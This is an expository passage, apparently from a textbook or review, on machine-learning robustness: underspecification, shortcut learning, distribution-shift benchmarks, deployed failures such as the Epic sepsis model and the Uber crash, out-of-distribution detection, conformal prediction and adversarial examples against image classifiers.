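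They worked with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one checkpoint pretrained on a much bigger image collection, changing only the seed and the way they initialised fine-tuning. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, digitally corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

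| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best test score would not have picked the most robust one. Two of the copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images.

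However, underspecification does not account for most of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, against a spread of 2.4 points between copies. On ObjectNet, the loss was 50 points and the spread 0.2 points. If training were equally likely to produce good and bad models, retraining with new seeds should sometimes produce a good one, but none of the 50 attempts did. The seeds covered only a small part of the models that fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so better models may exist that this procedure never finds.

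D'Amour and colleagues also found smaller but more practical differences in medical models. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their starting values for fine-tuning, performed similarly on images from four types of camera that had supplied training images. Their performance varied more on a fifth type that had supplied none, and sampling error would not easily explain the difference. In a similar test of a model for skin conditions, accuracy varied between copies especially for one skin type, though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

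### Shortcuts and the pneumonia models

Training favours some of the models that fit the data over others, and it often settles on one that uses a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons.

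All three rules would have scored well on held-back pictures from the same source, so an ordinary test could not have shown which one the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because a huge collection can contain the same regularities as a small one, such as cows usually being photographed on grass. Design choices can rule out particular shortcuts. For example, a convolutional network could not have used position in the star and moon task, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

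Sometimes the shortcut is the best available rule for the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious moles. The ink carries information about a doctor's judgement that the photograph may not contain, so a model that didn't use it would score worse on the held-back images. A developer would have to accept that lower score to get a model that works on unmarked skin. The stars and moons example involves no such conflict, and extra tests would be enough to find a better model.

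In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a shortcut of this kind. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against roughly 1 per cent at the other two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

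A model trained on pooled chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sites, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A separate network identified which of the two sites an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, probably helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Scoring every Mount Sinai patient higher than every NIH patient would have given an AUC of about 0.86 on the pooled test, using no information about the lungs.

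That alone doesn't show that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When it was equally common at both, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on the held-back images. When it was ten times as common at one site as at the other, the score on held-back images rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. A model that had only become better at recognizing pneumonia in the lungs would have improved on both. Still, in only three of five comparisons did the model do significantly worse at an unfamiliar hospital than at a familiar one.

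A model can perform worse on new data even when the data come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that identified COVID-19 from chest X-rays on two data sets from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the data set that had supplied its training images and 0.67 on the other, which included patients from almost a year later.

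### Benchmarks of distribution shift

Researchers can't tell from single cases how large such losses usually are, so they have built collections of tests with known shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested models under almost no shift. They gathered 10,000 new test images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The ranking of the models barely changed, which suggests that years of competition on the old test set had not simply rewarded models tuned to it.

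Most of that loss came from noise in the ratings the team used to match the difficulty of the two sets, which recorded how well people thought each picture fitted its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for the noise and estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The retest is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than the full drop would imply, but it does show that a difference in data collection too subtle for careful researchers to notice can change measured accuracy by several points.

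*WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) presents ten data sets with shifts that arise in actual applications. One contains tissue images from five hospitals, which a model must classify as tumour or normal. Standard training on three of the hospitals gave 93.2 per cent accuracy on new images from those hospitals, but 70.3 per cent at a hospital absent from training. Accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of more than 6 points, a much larger effect of underspecification than D'Amour and colleagues found on ObjectNet. Another data set contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. A score that averages performance over species fell from 47 to 31 when the model was tested on photographs from cameras in new places.

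Developers could manage losses of this size more easily if they could predict them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on ordinary test data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, including the new ImageNet images and the animal-camera photos, the points lay close to a straight line after a standard rescaling of the axes. Under these shifts, models that scored higher on ordinary data reliably scored higher on shifted data, even though both scores fell short of what a user might want.

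The line also gives a way to recognise a model that is unusually robust. Its effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary score:

$$\text{effective robustness}(h) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(h) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(h)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the fitted line. If models with 76 per cent ordinary accuracy typically get 64 per cent on shifted images, one that gets 70 per cent has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that improves from 64 to 70 per cent only because its ordinary accuracy rose has gained no effective robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that few had much effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied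 data.

The linear relation doesn't hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found a weak relation for the tissue images and for some artificial corruptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared models trained in much the same way. An inverse relation fits the example of the surgeons' ink, where a better test score requires more reliance on a misleading feature.

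Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks probably do not test reliance on shortcuts very well. If a benchmark changed a shortcut enough to hurt the models that rely on it, ordinary and shifted accuracy should not rise together, yet on most of these benchmarks they do. A close linear relationship between the two is therefore perhaps less reassuring than Miller's results suggest.

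The same doubt applies to a well-known negative result about specialised training methods. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test bed of seven image data sets, each containing several kinds of source, such as photographs and sketches. They trained models on all but one kind of source and tested them on the remaining one. When every method got the same network, the same tuning effort and the same rule for choosing the final model, none of those designed for distribution shift beat ordinary empirical risk minimisation by more than about one point in average accuracy. Many earlier gains had apparently come from more careful tuning. But if Salaudeen and colleagues are right, a method that removes shortcuts may have little chance to show an advantage on data sets of this kind.

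Recent models have much higher absolute accuracy, so the older ObjectNet figures no longer show what the best systems can do. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, report 85.4 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, 80.2 per cent on the new images of Recht and colleagues and 88.2 per cent on ObjectNet, where the ResNet-50 copies scored about 26. Their model learned from billions of captioned pictures, so objects in odd positions are much less novel to it. How far such pretraining removes the underlying limit is a separate question.

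Newer tests also vary the strength of a shift. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add 14 changes of weather or style to ImageNet-like pictures, each at five levels of severity, and tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of the models depended on both the kind of change and its severity, so a model that led in light snow could fall behind in heavy snow. A single average over shifts would hide these differences. Some errors may come from the generator, however, because an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 74 per cent of a sample of generated pictures with no added weather or style.

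### Failures in hospitals and on roads

Benchmarks test a model without the sensors, thresholds, hand-written rules and people that surround it in deployment. When a deployed system fails on an unfamiliar case, the learned model may be only partly responsible. In *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, a letter to practitioners, Andrew Ng describes two cases where the learned model itself stopped working well. An inspection system trained on a month of images from one factory got worse after the lighting changed, and a speech recogniser trained mostly on adults got worse as its users became younger. He also writes that most of the practical robustness problems he sees involve unintentional changes.

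A well-documented medical case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the software company Epic sold to hospitals with its patient records system. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the alert threshold they studied, it raised alarms for 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

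The learned model failed to rank patients well, though part of the gap from Epic's figures may reflect a different definition of sepsis rather than different patients. The model may also have relied on a shortcut. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that its performance fell to roughly chance when only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect or treat sepsis were counted. Some of its apparent skill probably came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. Other failures were in how hospitals adopted and used the model. Few outsiders had checked its accuracy when hospitals adopted it, and they let it interrupt staff with about seven false alarms for every true one.

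The surrounding system was more to blame in the Uber crash of March 2018. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres.

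The perception software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", which looks like a model failing on a rare kind of input, but engineers' design choices made the failure much worse. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed emergency action for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had disabled the car maker's own automatic braking while its system was driving.

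The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. A classifier that was more accurate on rare pedestrians might have prevented the crash, but so might a program that kept tracking an object it could not classify.

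In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless cars whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports of cars hitting objects that a competent driver would have seen and avoided.

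A thin chain across a car park entrance is a plausible example of an input that is rare in training data and returns little signal to the sensors. But a car can also hit a chain it has detected if the planning software treats the chain as harmless or misjudges its position, and an outside observer can't tell these failures apart by watching the collision. Waymo corrected the behaviour with a software update in November 2024, so the cars on the road already had the repair by the time of the formal recall.

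## Recognising a novel input and declining to decide

A car that cannot identify an object could still slow down if its software detected that the object was unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs from outside the training distribution, so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person instead of choosing from its fixed list of outputs. The training sample is still fixed, however, so most detectors have to recognise novel inputs without any examples of them.

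### Confidence and familiarity

The obvious signal to use is the classifier's own confidence. A neural network computes a score called a logit, $z_k$, for each of its $K$ known classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so none is left for "something else". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat gets a logit of 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", which makes "cat" 99.8 per cent probable. A photograph of a fish might get 2 and −4. Both logits are much lower, but the gap is still 6, so the fish also gets a 99.8 per cent probability of being a cat.

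Low confidence is not a reliable sign of novelty either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and so have several correct labels. Classifiers were unsure about these photographs, although the photographs came from the training distribution. Using that uncertainty to distinguish them from images outside the distribution gave an AUC of only about 60 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

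### How the main detectors work

A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags those above a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) based the score on the simplest measure, the highest softmax probability, and flagged inputs for which it was low. They warned that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own. It can still rank inputs usefully, because novel inputs get lower values on average.

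The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The cat has an energy of about −10 and the fish about −2, so a threshold between them would catch the fish. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every logit for an image rises by the same amount. Training therefore does not directly require familiar images to have low energy. They often have it anyway, but a developer has to check that they do.

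Other detectors measure distance in feature space, meaning the list of numbers $f(x)$ that the network computes just before its logits. The developer averages the features of each class's training examples to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimates a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those centres. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest centre:

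$$s(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary a lot. The method fails when a novel input has familiar features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because telling cats from trucks does not require the features that separate cats from dogs. The AUC was 54 per cent.

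Detection can also depend on what a novelty looks like. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on pictures of metal nuts with added marks. One feature-based method had an AUC of 79 per cent for black marks, which resembled the part of the image that the classifier relied on. For blue marks its AUC was 42 per cent, which means it tended to rate nuts with blue marks as more familiar than clean ones.

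Outlier exposure supplies examples of novelty during training. The developer collects inputs $x'$ that belong to none of the known classes and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the network's output, and $u$ assigns every class a probability of $1/K$. The second term penalises confident answers on the outliers, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In tests by Li and colleagues, training with this penalty improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of known classes.

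A developer can instead add an explicit "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "anything else" class. It correctly classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

### Why density models can prefer foreign images

Density models estimate $p(x)$, the density of the training distribution at each input, without using labels. Flagging inputs with low estimated density can miss novel ones, as several studies have found that these models assign some unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. In the best-known case, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

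One reason is that the point of highest density can be unlike a typical example. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. A blank image, with every value 0, therefore has the maximum density, although the distribution practically never produces one. For a typical image the sum is about 3,072, so its log density is about 1,536 below the maximum. House numbers are smoother than most photographs and vary less, so they get higher densities for a similar reason.

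The more general problem is that density answers only half of the question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is novel are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar data estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data centred on 0 and novel data centred on 2, both with variance 1. The model that best fits the familiar data is centred on 0, and it gives novel values near 0 a high density and familiar values near −2 a low one. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data terribly but detects better, because its density falls steadily from left to right.

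### Flags when novelty is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 payments are novel, and the detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It flags 95 novel payments and 495 familiar ones, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+495} \approx 16\%$$

For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 per cent.

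Measured performance is often much worse than in this example. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives figures for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Using the highest softmax probability to catch 95 per cent of similar-looking outliers meant also flagging 55 per cent of familiar pictures. If 1 per cent of inputs were novel, fewer than 2 per cent of those flags would be right. Flagging fewer inputs reduces the false alarms but misses more outliers. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models and found that scores based on the logits missed over 60 per cent of outliers on average when the threshold let 95 per cent of familiar images pass.

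### Results on near and far outliers

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on common test sets. For CIFAR-100, the near outliers are pictures of other objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
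| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Outlier exposure | Not tested | Not tested | 88.3 | 81.4 |

Far outliers were much easier to detect on ImageNet, partly because the team had sorted the ImageNet outliers into near and far by how well detectors did on them. No method did best on every test. ASH, which reshapes the network's activations, scored 95.7 per cent on far ImageNet outliers, but on near outliers for the smaller CIFAR-10 collection it scored 13 points below the simple softmax method.

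Outlier exposure's 88.3 per cent is an average of two very different results. *AOE* (2026) lists 99.9 per cent on pictures from Tiny ImageNet and 76.7 per cent on pictures from CIFAR-10, where the softmax method scored 78.5. The benchmark's training outliers came from ImageNet, which is also the source of Tiny ImageNet, so the two sets shared a style of picture even though their classes did not overlap.

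Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much detectors gain in this way. They fitted a linear detector to a network's features, using familiar images and examples of outliers. In the usual test, the outliers are new images from the same collections that supplied the examples. Lee and Kang also tested the detector on outliers from collections that had supplied no examples.

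| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted, tested on the same outlier collection | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Fitted, tested on an unseen outlier collection | 91.7 | 74.7 |
| Not fitted to any outliers | 89.1 | 80.8 |

On ImageNet, fitting the detector to outliers still helped a little with unseen collections. On CIFAR-100, it made detection worse than using no outliers. The fitted detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections, a shortcut like the pneumonia model's use of the hospital. A developer who validates the detector on the same kind of outliers used to fit it would not notice this problem.

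### When detection is learnable

A theory of detection needs assumptions about which novel inputs might appear. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study algorithms that train only on familiar examples. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as its sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

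They prove that no algorithm can do this if every pair of distributions is possible. One obstacle is that the distributions may overlap. When the same input could come from either, the best answer depends on how common novel inputs are, and familiar examples contain no information about that. Even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Otherwise, inputs between the training examples could be either familiar or novel, much as the even-numbered points in the earlier construction could have either label.

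The positive results apply only to a narrower set of possibilities. If inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when the candidate models satisfy a compatibility condition. For each familiar distribution, a single candidate must come close to the lowest error both on familiar inputs and on every kind of outlier that could accompany that distribution.

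Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, which shows that detection is learnable if every novel input lies more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. Their algorithm accepts an input only if it is within $\tau$ of a training example. It therefore never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the familiar region. Filling in that region can take a very large sample. If each of 20 features spans ten steps of length $\tau$, the space contains $10^{20}$ cells, although real data occupy only a tiny fraction of them. Far outliers may well satisfy the distance condition, but a fraudster has an incentive to violate it by imitating honest payments.

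Li and colleagues object more broadly that the common methods measure the wrong quantity. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and distance scores measure how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution, and more data does not fix this. Some methods compare several models and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty, but as the models train on more familiar examples, their predictions converge on all inputs, including novel ones.

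To estimate how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Even with features from a very large network with self-supervised pretraining, which usually improves detection, the classifier's AUC was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier or earlier layers of the network might separate the images better. But their main argument doesn't depend on that number.

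An operator deciding when a model should abstain mainly wants to know whether its answer is likely to be wrong, so novelty may be the wrong test. A blurred photograph of a dog comes from a shifted distribution, but nobody needs to flag it if the model still answers "dog". When Zhang and colleagues counted such altered pictures of known classes as familiar, detecting novel inputs became considerably harder for every current method.

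### Abstention and calibration

Suppose checking a payment by hand costs £10 and approving a fraudulent one costs £40. If $p$ is the probability of fraud, approving the payment costs $40p$ on average, so a check is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 25 per cent. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 20 per cent of the payments to which the model gives a 20 per cent probability of fraud should be fraudulent. Developers can measure calibration on held-back examples and often correct it with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant chosen on those examples.

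The correction applies only to data like the examples. A payment might have a calibrated fraud probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25. If a data leak then causes label shift, tripling the share of fraud from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, the payment's odds also roughly triple, to 0.76, and its true fraud probability rises to 43 per cent. The company, still relying on the 20 per cent figure, approves the payment at an expected cost of £17 instead of spending £10 on a check. If it knew the new share of fraud, it could correct every probability in the same way. After a concept shift it would need new labels, because the inputs alone do not show which payments have become fraudulent.

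### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. For example, a hospital whose model sorts scans into normal, benign and malignant could require the set to contain the right label 95 per cent of the time.

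The hospital takes 999 labelled scans that it did not use for training and gives each the score $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is high if the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. It sorts the scores and finds the 950th smallest, $\hat q$. For a new scan, the set is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20 per cent. A scan with probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 per cent gets the single answer "normal". One with 50, 35 and 15 per cent gets "normal or benign", and the hospital can pass the scan to a radiologist.

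The guarantee requires the 999 scans and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption. The new scan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than $\hat q$. In general, with $n$ labelled scans and a permitted miss rate of $a$, the hospital uses the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$, and

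$$\Pr\big[y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big] \ge 1-a$$

This coverage is an average over all scans. If 4 per cent of scans are malignant, the sets could omit the right answer for all of them and still reach 95 per cent overall. The hospital can calibrate each diagnosis separately to prevent this, but this requires enough labelled scans of each.

Novel inputs violate the exchangeability assumption. If 10 per cent of scans come from a new machine, and the sets contain the right answer for only 70 per cent of those, overall coverage falls to 92.5 per cent. If those 10 per cent instead show a disease that is not on the list, no set can contain the right answer for them, and coverage falls to 85.5 per cent. Reweighting the labelled scans can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, but only if the hospital knows the weights and its labelled scans cover the range of new cases.

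The same ranking method can set the threshold of a novelty detector. It then limits false alarms on familiar inputs to, say, 5 per cent, but does not guarantee how many novel inputs the detector will catch.

### The cost of a fallback

Abstention is practical only if something else can handle the case. A radiology department that receives 10,000 scans a month, with the rates in the payment example, would have to review 590 flagged scans. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 49 hours, including 41 hours on familiar scans. If the detector flagged 55 per cent of familiar scans, the reviews would take about 460 hours, and the department might do better to read every scan without the model.

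A car cannot wait for a review, because at 70 kilometres an hour it travels about 19 metres every second and has to brake, steer or continue in the meantime. False alarms are dangerous because sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. If a detector checks ten images a second, a 5 per cent false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. These would come in clusters because consecutive images are similar, but a car still could not brake for each cluster. Uber delayed emergency action to try to avoid reacting to false alarms in this way.

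A less drastic fallback is to give a coarser answer. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) describes a disaster-response drone that recognises flooded land without identifying what kind of land is under the water. A car could similarly treat something as a moving obstacle of unknown type and keep tracking it. This works if the coarse category is reliable and is enough to choose an action.

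Human review can also supply the examples that the training sample lacked. When a radiologist diagnoses a flagged scan, the hospital gains a labelled example of an unfamiliar case. A lender gains no such label if its staff reject every flagged applicant.

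## Why small deliberate changes defeat accurate models

A novelty detector flags inputs unlike the training data, but an attacker can often succeed with an input that looks almost identical to a familiar one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an image classifier that was 94.8 per cent accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, about 3 per cent of the range.

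### Many small changes in the same direction

Suppose a linear model scores a photograph of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A positive score means "cat". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one, each change adds 0.0002 to the score, and together they add

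$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.0$$

If coin flips decide the signs instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$$

With $n$ inputs, the aligned change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the random one. A model can therefore be barely affected by the noise from a cheap camera and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size. If the model uses the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, the aligned change could raise a photograph's score from −1 to +1, and the estimated probability that it shows a cat from 27 to 73 per cent.

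Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of small deliberate changes on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. That change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

### Finding the direction in a deep network

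A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Training already uses backpropagation to compute how the loss depends on the parameters, and the same calculation can continue back to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then takes one step:

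$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A deep network's gradient changes as the input changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. If a step changes a pixel by more than $\epsilon$ in total, the attack reduces the change to $\epsilon$. This method is called projected gradient descent, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard test of robustness.

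### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can train a similar model, craft adversarial inputs against it, and submit them to the target. This often works even when the two models have different architectures or were trained on different examples. Any explanation of adversarial inputs also has to account for why they transfer between models.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They altered images of digits to fool one network, then tested a simple linear model and a strongly non-linear one on the altered images. When the network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. When the network and the non-linear model were both wrong, they did so 54.3 per cent of the time. Shared linear behaviour could therefore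 explain much, though not all, of why images altered to fool one model also fool others.

### Local linearity

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that linearity is also the primary cause of the vulnerability. Designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easy to train, so small changes to many inputs add up, as in the cat example. The success of attacks that take only a single gradient step supports this view.

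*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation of adversarial examples by dividing the straight line between an image and its altered version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The two images lay on different stretches, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The results do rule out a single linear stretch between the images, but small changes can still add up across many stretches if their slopes mostly agree in sign.

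Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. If a combination of pixels is almost constant in the training photographs, ordinary training barely constrains how the model responds to changes in it, and an attacker can make those changes.

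### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the vulnerable patterns are useful. A feature $f$ is a number computed from the input. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, it is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

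The shape of an animal's ears might help a model identify the animal even after someone makes a small deliberate change to the image, while a faint texture might help only when the image is unaltered. Ordinary training uses both features because both reduce the average loss.

Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures scored 63.3 per cent on ordinary test photographs, where guessing gives 10 per cent. In a harder version, all pictures from the same class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent. The small alterations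 must therefore contain patterns that help to classify real photographs.

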